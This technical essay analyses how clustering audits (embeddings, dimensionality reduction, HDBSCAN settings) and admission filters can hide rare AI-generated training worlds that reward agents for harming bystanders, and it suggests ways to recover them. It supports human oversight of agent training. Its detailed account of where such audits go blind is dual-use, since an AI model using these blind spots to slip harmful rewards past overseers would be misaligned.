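# How clustering audits of generated training worlds lose rare cases, and how to recover them

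## Generated training worlds and how an audit maps them

A generated world is an environment that one AI model makes and developers use to train another, called the agent. It can be a street scene that appears as video and responds to key presses, or a small program that simulates a shop's order system and returns a score for every order the agent handles correctly. Generators can make thousands of these worlds, far too many for people to look through one at a time. An auditor who wants to know what an agent has practised can instead read a map, in which software has grouped similar worlds and named each group. Published maps mostly cover conversations and training episodes (an episode is one complete run of an agent in one world), so using them on generated worlds is an extrapolation. Maps work well for common kinds of world but badly for rare types, each of which makes up a very small share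 of the set (typically under 0.1%) and may be what the auditor most needs to see.

### Code worlds and video worlds

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as a set of rules that a computer can execute, and write it as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y).

S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take, and T is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. O is the set of things the agent can observe, and Ω is the channel through which it observes them. Y is the set of feedback signals: rewards, scores, and the results of automatic tests. Y deserves most of an auditor's attention because training strengthens whatever behaviour these signals reward.

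A language model can write the parts of a training world as code or text. Zhang and colleagues describe the code approach as a function E = g(z), where z is a random draw of settings such as layout, characters and objectives. The same z gives the same world, so an auditor can rerun it, and programmers can test whether the rules behave as intended. In a common hybrid, the code fixes the rules while a language model fills in web pages, people and stories. Worlds that share this code look different but follow the same rules. Two worlds can also look the same but differ in a single line of reward code. Zhang and colleagues want publishers of environment sets to report whether the worlds run, how reliable the signals are, and the set's coverage, complexity and cost, but a world that rewards damage could pass all of those checks.

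Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind, generates worlds as interactive video. Given a text prompt, it produces a scene that a user or an agent can move through at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). It generates each frame from the frames and actions before it, so an auditor has no file of rules to read. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the simulation responds only to the agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goal. The task and scoring therefore have to come from elsewhere, and an auditor of video worlds has to examine them together with the scene.

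### Agents tested in generated worlds and agents trained in them

News coverage often confuses training an agent in generated worlds with testing it there. The best-documented agent in Genie 3 is SIMA 2, also from Google DeepMind, which watches the screen and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) first trained it only in research environments and commercial video games, largely on recordings of people playing. They then placed it in new photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, where it could find its way to points of interest. This was a qualitative test, and the agent was not trained on anything it did there.

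In a separate experiment in the same report, SIMA Team did train an agent, using urban Genie 3 worlds for training and natural ones for testing. Tasks included finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. SIMA Team call this a "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a world model, which seems the right strength of claim for a small set of mostly navigation tasks. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), more boldly calls it "a major milestone".

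People need to write little of the training loop, which matters for an audit. In SIMA Team's full set-up, which they ran in the video game ASKA, one Gemini model proposes the tasks and another scores the attempts. If a world generator also makes the scenes, no person has written the scene, the task or the individual score. People did calibrate the scoring instructions against human preferences on a small set of recordings, but a set that small is unlikely to contain the rare cases.

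By late 2026, training in generated video worlds had advanced less than the headlines might suggest. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and opened it to a few trusted testers. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* quotes the company on "developing training environments for robots and agents" as one use. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the company also says that such worlds could train agents like SIMA, but this is a stated aim, not a report of completed training. The same article describes a robotics experiment in which a Gemini model broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, which is closer to rehearsal. Both outlets say Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That seems inconsistent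 with the "few minutes" that Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave for Genie 3, but the episodes are short by either figure.

Training inside a learned simulation doesn't always require a large collection of worlds. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their agent Dreamer 4 inside a model of one game, Minecraft. A developer can study one simulated game at length, but the sampling problem begins when the generator produces a different world for every prompt. Ball and Spencer (2025), in *Genie 3*, present this "unlimited curriculum" as the promise of the technology.

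### Forty worlds in 100,000

A set of 100,000 generated worlds, each with a scene, a task and a reward, might include 40 (0.04%) in which the reward goes up when the agent harms bystanders. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the generator wrote a reward for clearing obstacles from a path and counted people as obstacles.

Even 40 worlds can account for many training episodes. If training runs to 10 million episodes spread evenly over the set, the agent spends 4,000 of them in the 40 worlds. The episodes may also be spread unevenly. SIMA Team note that their task-setting model can steer practice toward tasks on which the agent is likely to make progress. Such a schedule can repeatedly pick worlds where the score climbs quickly, and hurting bystanders may be a quick way to raise it. If the schedule picks the 40 worlds ten times as often as the others, the 4,000 episodes become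 about 40,000.

A few episodes might also be enough to teach an agent a harmful strategy. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so an agent that finds a harmful shortcut with a large reward early in training may keep using it. An agent can also apply what it learns in one kind of world to others. For example, training in urban scenes improved SIMA 2's performance in natural ones. Those gains were mostly in navigation, though, and a harmful strategy might not spread as easily or from as little practice.

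The simplest audit is to draw worlds at random and look at them. At five minutes per world, the whole set would take over 8,300 hours. Suppose the review budget, the number of worlds that people can inspect by hand, is 1,000, which is about two working weeks for one person. Each of the 40 worlds then has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the chance that all 40 stay out of it is about

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

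The sample contains at least one rare world only about 33% of the time. It contains two or more about 6% of the time, and a reviewer who sees only one may dismiss it as a glitch. The audit's recall, the share of the rare worlds present that a reviewer gets to see, is 1% on average. A 95% chance of including at least one rare world would require a sample of roughly 7,200 worlds and 600 hours.

Clustering may get around this problem. Suppose software sorts the set into 500 groups and puts all 40 harmful worlds into their own group, with a name like "reward for hitting pedestrians". A person can read 500 names in an afternoon and would be unlikely to miss that one. This only works if the harmful worlds form their own group, the name describes them accurately, and it appears in the list the person reads.

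### From worlds to a map

The pipeline begins by describing each world in words, because most tools for this job work on text. A language model reads the code, or looks at frames from an episode, and writes a few sentences on the setting, the task and what earns reward. Later steps depend on this description, so if it mentions a warehouse, a trolley and a delivery deadline but omits the reward for knocking people over, they cannot recover that detail.

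Descriptions based on episodes have a particular weakness, and a formula from Zhang and colleagues makes it precise. They measure how different two environments E and E′ are, from the agent's side, by

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D(P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′)).

Here z is one record of an observation, an action and the signal that came back, H is the number of steps, and Π is the collection of policies (ways of acting) that serve as probes. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the supremum gives the largest difference that any probe reveals. Let E be one of the 40 worlds and E′ a copy in which damage earns nothing. If no policy in Π ever hurts a bystander, the two worlds produce the same records and the distance is zero, so an auditor who watches only careful agents cannot tell them apart. Reading the reward code would reveal the difference. For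 a video world, the nearest equivalent is to read the scoring model's instructions and test how it scores harmful attempts.

Next, an embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that similar texts lie close together. The list represents the whole description. If nine words out of 120 concern the reward for damage and most of the rest concern a warehouse, the world will probably be grouped with other warehouse worlds.

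Most pipelines then reduce the several hundred numbers to a handful, because many clustering methods work poorly in high dimensions, and to two for plotting. This can remove rare features. Principal component analysis, the classical method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A feature that shifts a share p of the items by a distance d contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For the 40 worlds, p is 0.0004, which gives about 0.0004d², while a feature that splits the set in half gives 0.25d², about 625 times as much. Without adjustment, the method will keep the distinction between indoor and outdoor worlds and may well drop the one between harmful and harmless worlds. UMAP, a popular alternative, is designed to preserve which items are near neighbours, so a small, tight group is more likely to remain distinct, although distances between groups on a UMAP plot are hard to interpret.

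The audit then clusters the items. Some algorithms, such as k-means, assign every item to one of a fixed number of clusters, while others, such as HDBSCAN, look for dense regions and can leave an item out of every cluster. A language model then names each cluster, usually from a sample of its members. Suppose all 40 harmful worlds are in a cluster of 3,000 warehouse worlds, and the naming model receives 50 descriptions from that cluster. The sample has about a 49% chance of including at least one harmful world, and one description in 50 is unlikely to change the name.

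The auditor ends up with a list or picture of the clusters, with their names, sizes and perhaps short summaries. She spends the review budget on the clusters that look worrying, so one called "warehouse deliveries under time pressure" will be a low priority.

### Three ways to lose a rare type

A clustering algorithm gives a noise label (−1 in HDBSCAN) to any item it places in no cluster. The 40 worlds can get this label because they are scattered or because they are few. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the algorithm accepts no cluster with fewer than 50 items, so the 40 worlds cannot form their own cluster however similar they are. They remain in the data, but many audits never examine the items labeled as noise. If a fifth of the set is labeled as noise, that is 20,000 worlds. Even if all 40 are among them, they make up 0.2% of the noise, which is five times their share of the full set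 but still far too little to notice by browsing.

Absorption places rare items in a larger cluster whose name and summary do not mention them. The warehouse cluster is one example. In another, the 40 worlds have different settings, so four of them go to each of ten clusters about streets, hospitals, building sites and so on. Nothing on the map shows that anything is missing, because every world is in a cluster with a plausible name. Absorption is therefore harder to suspect than noise, where the auditor has a count of what the algorithm left out.

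Suppression happens later, after the 40 worlds have formed a cluster, possibly with an accurate name. An aggregation threshold then removes the cluster from the output because it has fewer than a set number of items, users or organisations. A threshold of 50 items, for example, would remove these worlds even though the audit was meant to find them. Such thresholds usually exist to protect privacy, because a tiny group of conversations might identify a person. Generated worlds seldom raise that concern, but an auditor may inherit a threshold from a tool built for conversations, or set one to keep the list short.

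The same 40 worlds can be lost in all of these ways at once, with some in the noise pile, some in large clusters and a few in a group below the threshold. The residual is everything the finished map does not show as a named group: the noise, the suppressed groups and the members of large clusters that fit poorly there. An auditor can look for most of the lost worlds in the residual. But a harmful world whose description never mentioned the damage fits its cluster well, so the auditor has to describe it again to find it.

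## What published environment sets report about their own variety

Developers who publish a set of generated worlds usually offer evidence that the worlds differ, such as a count of topics, an average distance or a plot. These measures mostly reflect how evenly the set covers its common kinds, so an auditor cannot rely on them to tell whether it contains a rare type. They also describe only the worlds that passed automatic checks, which can be considerably fewer than the generator made.

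### 3,300 worlds under 28 labels

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generated 3,300 worlds for training and testing language-model agents, at one to three cents each. They start with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each day when truck space is limited. A solver computes the best possible result before any world exists. A language model called the setter then uses the problem's numbers and a passage from a real document to write a story that fits both, with a database, at least ten tools and instructions for the agent. From a passage about hardware, for example, the setter created a distribution centre in Shenzhen where the agent orders servo motors, optical encoders and thermal units for six days.

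The reward also comes from the solved problem:

r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here u is what the agent's decisions earned, u₀ is what a simple default policy earns, and u* is the optimum. No language model judges the outcome, which removes one common source of faulty rewards.

Each source passage carries one of 28 topic labels, and Shen and colleagues use these labels to describe the set's variety. The largest label has 4.67% of the worlds, where an equal split would give every label 3.57%. They also report a normalized entropy of 0.997. Entropy measures how evenly items are spread over labels. If pᵢ is the share of worlds with label i, then

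H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With K labels, H reaches its maximum, log K, when all the shares are equal. Dividing H by log K gives the normalized entropy, which runs from 0 (every world has the same label) to 1 (an even split).

If 100 worlds are split evenly among four labels, the normalized entropy is 1. If the split is 40, 30, 20 and 10, H is about 1.28 and log 4 is about 1.39, so the normalized entropy is 0.92. With a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1, it drops to 0.12. A value of 0.997 over 28 labels therefore means a very even spread.

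But the labels belong to the passages given to the setter, so a world would keep its label even if the setter used little of the passage. The entropy is mainly evidence that Shen and colleagues drew their passages evenly and that their checks didn't badly skew the mix. It also reveals little about what the agent practises, because each of the 2,200 training worlds poses one of three kinds of problem (inventory, routing or negotiation), whatever its topic.

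### Why a rare type doesn't move the figure

Suppose a set has 2,800 harmless worlds, with 100 under each of 28 labels. Its normalized entropy is exactly 1. Replacing one world under each label with a world that rewards harm makes 1% of the set harmful, but the entropy is still 1 because every label still has 100 worlds. Replacing 50 under each label makes half the set harmful, and the entropy still doesn't change. The formula uses only each label's share of the set, so a type that makes up the same fraction of every label has no effect on the result.

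Normalized entropy barely changes even if the harmful worlds are all in one topic. If 100,000 worlds are split equally over 28 labels, adding 40 harmful ones to a single label raises its count from about 3,571 to 3,611 and changes the normalized entropy by less than one part in a million. Giving the 40 their own 29th label would require already knowing about them. It would lower the figure from 1 to about 0.990, mostly because the formula would then divide by log 29 instead of log 28, and a reader would probably take that for a slightly uneven set.

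Averages over pairs of worlds have much the same weakness. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) reports an average Jaccard distance of 0.976 between the tool sets of 200 generated online-shop worlds. This distance is 0 when two worlds have identical tools and 1 when they share none, so the shops share very few tools on average. But in a set of 100,000 worlds, only about 0.08% of pairs include at least one of 40 rare worlds. Those 40 could shift the average by at most 0.0008, even if they shared no tools with any other world.

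Other developers use embeddings to assess variety. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that the embeddings of its 1,000 worlds stay about equally spread out as the pool grows, and that the duplicate rate for functions across worlds is 0.0%. This is decent evidence that the generator doesn't keep writing the same world. *EnvScaler* (2026) plots 191 theme descriptions in two dimensions and presents their wide scatter as evidence of variety. If rare worlds occur at a rate of 0.04%, a set of 191 has only about a 7% chance of containing one, so inspecting every point on such a plot would reveal very little about what the generator would produce in a run of 100,000.

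*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) criticises measures based on surface information such as task descriptions, and proposes comparing worlds by the abilities they demand. That seems better than comparing topics for choosing useful training worlds, but it may not be enough for an audit, because steering a trolley to meet a deadline takes much the same ability whether or not the reward goes up when the trolley hits someone. Under the checklist by Zhang and colleagues, publishers would report coverage of feedback signals as well as tools and rules, which would at least direct attention to the reward.

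### Worlds lost before clustering

An admission filter is an automatic check that a world must pass before it enters the set. Typical filters test whether the world runs, whether an agent can solve it and whether its reward is consistent. They remove worlds before clustering starts, and so before any of the three losses that a map can cause.

Shen and colleagues require a world's code and tools to run without errors, and the default policy's result to fall within a sensible range. For problem families whose solutions can be replayed, a program also runs the optimal policy in the world and must reach the result that the solver computed earlier. About 65.6% of the admitted worlds passed on the setter's first attempt, and the average was 1.41 attempts. For 3,300 worlds, that implies roughly 1,350 failed attempts, which the topic statistics leave out.

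Filters can also change the mix of worlds. In a small test, Shen and colleagues asked a weaker setter for ten worlds from each of three problem families. Nine inventory worlds, eight routing worlds and four scheduling worlds passed, so scheduling made up a third of the requests but only 19% of the worlds that passed. All 30 worlds from a stronger setter passed, so the imbalance came from the weaker model's difficulty with scheduling problems. A rare type that is hard to write correctly could lose share in the same way.

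A discarded world can't train the agent, so losing a harmful world at the filter is much less serious than missing one in the finished set. But the auditor still loses some evidence. If a generator produces 200 harmful worlds and the filter rejects 160 of them because they crash, the auditor has 40 left to find and will underestimate how often the generator makes them. If a later version of the generator writes cleaner code, all 200 might pass the filter.

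*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of what its filters removed. Several of the same researchers also worked on the checklist above. A language model wrote 100 themes for small game-like worlds, and coding agents turned the themes into programs. In the first check, a simple agent played each world briefly, and worlds that crashed or hung were removed. The second check generated levels and tested, for instance, whether the goal was reachable. In the third, a weaker and a stronger language model both played each world. Zhang and colleagues discarded the world if the weaker model consistently earned more, because they took this as a sign that the reward was close to random.

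A person had reviewed 25 of the themes before any coding began. The success rates that Zhang and colleagues report give these counts:

| Worlds remaining | 75 themes without review | 25 themes with review |
|---|---:|---:|
| After the test run | 66 | 24 |
| After the level check | 64 | 23 |
| After the reward check | 45 | 20 |
| Overall success rate | 60% | 80% |

The three checks removed 35 worlds, 22 of them at the last stage. Zhang and colleagues chose 36 worlds with varied rules and moderate difficulty from the 65 that passed. The published set therefore contains about a third of the themes they started with, and clustering it cannot show what the other 64 were like.

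The reward check could behave oddly with harmful worlds. Suppose a world rewards hurting bystanders, and the weaker model does it while the stronger one refuses. The weaker model gets more reward, so the filter discards the world as unreliable. If both models hurt bystanders and the stronger one does it more efficiently, the filter keeps the world. Zhang and colleagues didn't design the check for such cases, and it may still be a reasonable test of whether skill leads to higher reward, but passing it is no evidence that a world is safe.

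### What the human reviewers caught

In AutoEnv, the review covered the written theme. A reviewer noted what was vague, missing or contradictory and sent instructions back to the language model, which rewrote the text. One theme described a dream with strange rooms, coloured doors and a portal that might need a key. The revised version set a limit of 40 steps, specified that red and blue doors swap destinations in anti-gravity rooms, and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the portal with the key in time and 0 otherwise.

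Zhang and colleagues credit this work with the rise from 60% to 80%, mainly because it reduced inconsistent rules. That is plausible, but the groups are small enough that chance could explain the gap. A standard two-sided test comparing 45 successes out of 75 with 20 out of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.07.

They don't mention looking for harm. A reviewer who did look could have missed some, because the review came before the code, and a mistake such as counting people as obstacles may only arise when a coding agent writes the reward. Catching that mistake requires reviewing the finished program too.

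### Harmful worlds that run correctly

One of the worlds made by Shen and colleagues has the agent deliver educational kits to seven remote sites over three days. Each delivered kit adds 4.23 to the reward, and each late kit subtracts 1.60 per day. The same mathematics could describe delivering insulin to clinics. If one clinic were far enough away, the best-scoring policy might be to leave it without supplies and accept the penalty. This altered world would still run, and a replay of the optimal policy would match the solver's answer exactly. It would pass admission because the reward reproduces the original problem, which has no term for what happens to the patients.

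AutoEnv contains a milder, deliberate version of this mismatch. In 8 of its 36 worlds, the words suggest the opposite of what the rules do. In Zhang and colleagues' example, poison restores health and water reduces it. These worlds are puzzles that test whether an agent learns from experience, and nothing suggests that they are dangerous. They passed the filters because their rules are consistent, which is what the filters test.

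Shen and colleagues also audited 80 held-out worlds after generation, ten from each of eight problem families. They ran an optimal, a default and an idle policy twice in every world, for a total of 480 runs. Nothing crashed, repeated runs gave the same results, and no result exceeded the computed optimum. This is good evidence that the worlds work as intended. But if rare worlds occur at a rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 80 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The audit also compared numbers, so the insulin world would have passed too. It left out negotiation, one of the three families used for training, because the replay method doesn't support it.

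Filters for physical scenes have a similarly narrow purpose. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model rearranges furniture to make navigation harder. If a move would push a chair into a bed, the software stops the chair at the last collision-free position. The paper also proposes checking that the task remains solvable. Neither check would detect a task that rewards the agent for running into people.

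Even ordinary faults get past the checks developers make before training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its environments before training, followed by 305 merged fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment exposed the correct solution through a project's version history, and another included problems with empty statements. Not all of these environments were generated by models, so the numbers don't give a fault rate for generated worlds, but they suggest that some problems become visible only when a capable agent is trying hard to raise its score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also describes auditing episodes and running adversarial tests, both before and during training.

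A shared standard might make such checks easier to compare. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, finds no shared standard even for judging whether a generated environment is correct, because each project uses tests specific to its own domain. Agreeing on which worlds are harmful will presumably take longer.

### The missing audit

As of November 2026, there seems to be no published audit that clusters a world generator's output and reports what share of the worlds ended up as noise or were discarded, although AI companies may have done this privately. The nearest case is probably *X-Coder* (2026), which embedded a random sample of 10,000 generated programming tasks, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and used k-means to form ten clusters of between 529 and 1,612 tasks. A type that makes up 0.04% of the sample would have four tasks, so it would be inside a cluster at least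 130 times its size. K-means assigns every task to a cluster, so there is no noise share to report.

*Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) uses HDBSCAN before generation, to cluster real accident reports. The clusters, such as falls from a height, then guide the generation of hazard scenes. The developers set the minimum cluster size to 30, partly to suppress spurious small clusters. A kind of accident with only 20 reports therefore can't form its own cluster, and the generator may never receive it as a theme.

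## How HDBSCAN turns a small group into noise or absorbs it

HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) finds crowded regions among the embeddings and treats each as a possible cluster. Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced it in 2013, and the free Python libraries hdbscan and scikit-learn include it. It suits an unfamiliar set because the auditor doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) recommends it as the default choice for clustering in general.

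A textbook chapter called *HDBSCAN* explains the method with islands in a rising sea. The embeddings form a landscape that is highest where items are most crowded. As the water rises, a single landmass breaks into islands, which shrink and may break up again. HDBSCAN favours islands that keep a lot of land above water for a long time. Forty harmful worlds in a set of 100,000 can form a steep but very narrow island. Whether HDBSCAN keeps them as a cluster, absorbs them into a larger one or labels them noise depends on a few settings and on how the density of items varies around them.

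### How HDBSCAN measures crowding

For each world x, HDBSCAN finds the core distance κ(x), which is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The setting min_samples determines k. The mutual reachability distance between two worlds is then

d_mut(x, y) = max(κ(x), κ(y), d(x, y)),

where d is the ordinary distance between their embeddings. Density is the inverse of this distance:

λ = 1 / d_mut.

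Suppose k is 10 and two harmful worlds lie 0.04 apart, each with its tenth neighbour 0.1 away. Their mutual reachability distance is 0.1, so λ is 10. A stray world might lie 0.3 from its nearest neighbour but 0.8 from its tenth. Its mutual reachability distance to every other world is then at least 0.8, so its λ never exceeds 1.25. These large distances stop a thin trail of strays from joining two crowded regions into one. A larger k smooths the density estimate and removes small peaks, which could include the rare type.

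### Two settings with one default

The parameters min_cluster_size and min_samples do different jobs, but in both libraries min_samples defaults to the value of min_cluster_size. *Persistent Multiscale Density-based Clustering* (Bot, McInnes and Aerts, 2025) traces this default to a 2015 recommendation by Campello and colleagues to treat the two as a single setting.

Both settings default to 5, but researchers with large sets often choose much higher values. *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026), which studies radio bursts from a repeating source in space, uses a minimum size of 100 so that only large groups count. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025), which maps research papers, uses a minimum size of 1,000 and sets the neighbourhood separately at 100. An auditor with 100,000 worlds might similarly choose a higher value, such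 as 50, to get a readable list of names.

With the shared default, min_samples then becomes 50 as well. If the 40 harmful worlds all lie within 0.1 of one another and at least 0.5 from every other world, each has only 39 neighbours inside the group. Its fiftieth neighbour is outside, so its core distance is at least 0.5, and so is its mutual reachability distance to every other member of the group. With min_samples at 10, the group would hold together up to λ = 10. At 50, its members separate from one another by λ = 2, which is about the density at which the group separates from its surroundings, so it barely exists as a separate cluster. Moving the 40 worlds closer together wouldn't help. Lowering min_cluster_size to 15 while min_samples stays at 50 wouldn't help either, because core distances depend on min_samples, not min_cluster_size.

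The libraries also count neighbours differently. According to scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* reference page, min_samples includes the world itself in scikit-learn but not in hdbscan. The explanatory text in *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, by McInnes, Astels and Healy, says that hdbscan includes it too, but the code below that text finds the min_samples + 1 nearest points, the first of which is the world itself. A type with 40 members therefore needs min_samples of at most 39 in hdbscan, or 40 in scikit-learn, to keep its core distances inside the group.

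The obvious remedy is to set min_samples low, separately from min_cluster_size. But a density estimate from very few neighbours is unstable and produces small, meaningless peaks. Bot and colleagues found that when they varied the two settings together, HDBSCAN's labels on their example data changed considerably at low values. For an audit, some spurious clusters are probably better than a missing one.

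### From links to labels

HDBSCAN next builds a minimum spanning tree, a network of links that connects all the worlds with the smallest possible total mutual reachability distance. For 100,000 worlds, the tree has 99,999 links. HDBSCAN then removes the links from longest to shortest, and each removal splits one group in two. The water level, λ, rises as HDBSCAN moves to shorter links.

Most of these splits detach a single world or a handful. HDBSCAN therefore simplifies the record into a condensed tree by comparing each part with min_cluster_size. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) describes three possible outcomes:

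- If both parts reach the minimum, the parent ends and two new clusters begin.
- If only one part reaches it, that part continues as the parent, and the worlds in the smaller part fall out.
- If neither part reaches it, the cluster ends.

Each cluster in the condensed tree gets a stability score, which corresponds to the volume of its island above the water level at which it first appeared:

S(C) = Σ (λ_exit(x) − λ_birth(C)), summed over every world x in C.

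Here λ_birth is the density at which the cluster separated from its parent, and λ_exit is the density at which a world leaves it. When a cluster splits into two new ones, all its remaining members leave at the density of the split.

The standard selection method, called "excess of mass", works upward from the smallest clusters. If the children's total stability exceeds the parent's, HDBSCAN keeps the children and passes their total up the tree for the next comparison. Otherwise it keeps the parent and discards the clusters below it. By default it never selects the cluster that contains the whole set. Each world takes the label of the selected cluster above it in the tree, or −1, the noise label, if there is none.

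### The same 40 worlds as a cluster, as members and as noise

For example, a parent cluster of 340 warehouse worlds might form at λ = 1 with min_samples set to 10. Forty of the worlds reward the agent for hitting people, and the other 300 involve ordinary deliveries. The two groups split at λ = 2. The 300 stay together until λ = 4, and the 40 stay together until λ = 10 because they are much closer to each other.

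With a minimum cluster size of 15, both parts qualify as clusters:

- parent: 340 × (2 − 1) = 340
- ordinary worlds: 300 × (4 − 2) = 600
- harmful worlds: 40 × (10 − 2) = 320

The children total 920, more than the parent's 340, so the harmful worlds become a cluster. The naming model then receives only harmful worlds when it names that cluster.

With a minimum size of 50, the 40 don't qualify. They fall out at λ = 2, while the 300 continue as the parent until λ = 4. The parent's stability is now

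40 × (2 − 1) + 300 × (4 − 1) = 940.

The cluster has no child clusters to be compared with, so HDBSCAN selects it. HDBSCAN also gives the 40 worlds this cluster's label, because they belonged to it before they fell out. A world's membership strength is its exit λ divided by the highest λ in its cluster, so theirs is 2 / 4 = 0.5. An auditor who ignores membership strengths sees one cluster of 340 delivery worlds.

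If the minimum stays at 50 but the 300 split at λ = 3 into two groups of 150, the parent's stability becomes 40 × (2 − 1) + 300 × (3 − 1) = 640. If the two groups last until λ = 6, their combined stability is 300 × (6 − 3) = 900, so HDBSCAN selects them. The 40 belong to neither and become noise. If the two groups last only until λ = 5, their combined stability is 600, so HDBSCAN selects the parent, and the 40 are members again, at a strength of 2 / 3. The harmful worlds are identical in all these versions, so at a minimum of 50, whether they become noise or members depends on their ordinary neighbours.

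The libraries' code follows the same steps. In *_tree.pyx* from scikit-learn 1.7.2, when a split produces a part smaller than the minimum cluster size, each world in that part gets its own row in the condensed tree, under the parent and with the λ of the split. The selection step replaces a parent with its children only if their total stability is strictly greater than the parent's. The labelling step then gives each world the label of its nearest selected cluster up the tree, or −1 if there is none. McInnes's code in *hdbscan tree*, from version 0.8.27 of the hdbscan library, does the same.

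The documentation for both libraries says that groupings smaller than the minimum will be left as noise, and Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, also say that lost points count as noise. In the code, this is true only if HDBSCAN selects no cluster above them in the hierarchy. An auditor who relies on these descriptions could search the whole noise list for the 40 worlds and not find them, because they are in a cluster called "warehouse deliveries".

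The condensed tree still contains a trace of the group. The rows for all 40 worlds have the same parent and exactly the same λ, because the worlds left the cluster together. The hdbscan library can export this tree as a table, so an auditor can look for large blocks of worlds that leave a surviving cluster at the same density, and read a few from each. Small ties can happen by chance, but a block of 40 is worth checking. The trace probably disappears if min_samples is larger than the group, because each world's core distance then depends on a different neighbour outside the group, and the worlds tend to leave one at a time.

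### Excess of mass and leaf selection

A group that exceeds the minimum size and wins its own split can still lose further up the tree. Return to the minimum of 15, and suppose the 340 worlds came from a larger warehouse cluster of 3,000, born at λ = 0.2. At λ = 1 it split into the 340 and another 2,660, which stayed together until λ = 1.5. The large cluster's stability is

3,000 × (1 − 0.2) = 2,400.

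The clusters below it have a total stability of 2,250, with 920 from the earlier split and 2,660 × (1.5 − 1) = 1,330 from this one. HDBSCAN therefore selects the large cluster, which absorbs the 40 harmful worlds into a group 75 times their size. Stability is summed over a cluster's members, so a small group must persist across a very wide range of densities to affect the result. Here the 40 worlds contributed 320, while the totals being compared were both above 2,000.

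The alternative, "leaf" selection, ignores stability and takes every cluster in the condensed tree that has no smaller cluster below it. It would keep the 40 harmful worlds in this example, no matter how large the clusters above them are. The hdbscan library's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends it to users who get one large cluster and want finer detail. Leaf selection can't recover a group below the minimum size, because such a group never appears as a cluster in the tree.

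Leaf selection also produces more fragments and more noise. A world that falls out of a large cluster before that cluster splits isn't in any leaf, so it becomes noise. Bot and colleagues tested both methods on 17 datasets with known classes, using a minimum size of 4. They scored the results by adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement between two groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Excess of mass averaged 0.58 and leaf selection 0.16. They say leaf selection needs larger minimum sizes to perform well, so this was a harsh test of it. The index also measures agreement over pairs of items, and large classes supply most of the pairs, so a low score doesn't mean leaf selection would miss a tight group of 40.

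The max_cluster_size setting offers a compromise by limiting the size of the clusters that excess of mass can return. With a limit of 2,700, HDBSCAN rejects the cluster of 3,000 and keeps the 2,660, the 300 and the 40 as separate clusters. With a limit of 1,000, scikit-learn's code turns all 2,660 worlds into noise, because their cluster exceeds the limit and has no smaller clusters to replace it. The 40 keep their cluster, but the auditor's noise list becomes much longer.

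### Merging clusters that separate late

Malzer and Baum proposed another way to avoid fragments, using a distance threshold ε that the libraries call cluster_selection_epsilon. If a selected cluster separated from its parent at a distance below ε, HDBSCAN merges it into the nearest ancestor that separated at a distance above ε, or into the top-level cluster on that branch if there is no such ancestor.

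In the worked example, the group of 40 separated at λ = 2, a distance of 0.5. With ε at 0.4, it remains its own cluster. With ε at 0.6, HDBSCAN merges it into the parent cluster of 340, which separated at a distance of 1. The rule depends on how far a group lies from its surroundings, so even a very tight group can be merged. HDBSCAN can therefore easily merge harmful worlds with ordinary ones when their descriptions differ only in a sentence about the reward.

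Researchers usually have good reasons for choosing a large ε. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, sets it to 0.35 times the median distance between pairs of points, to stop HDBSCAN from cutting a nearly continuous band of data into tiny clusters. Those clusters would be misleading there because the study's purpose is to test whether distinct brain states exist. An auditor looking for a rare type has more reason to leave ε at its default of zero and accept the tiny clusters.

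### Membership strength and the GLOSH outlier score

Sorting each cluster's members by strength reveals absorbed worlds when the 40 fall out of the parent, since they have a strength of 0.5 and most of the 300 are probably closer to 1. It fails when HDBSCAN finds the 40 as a separate branch and then merges them upward, because the libraries cap a world's λ at the highest value the selected cluster reached before it split. In the cluster of 3,000, that value is 1. The harmful worlds last until λ = 10, but the cap reduces this to 1, so their strength is 1 / 1 = 1.0, the same as the warehouse cluster's most typical members.

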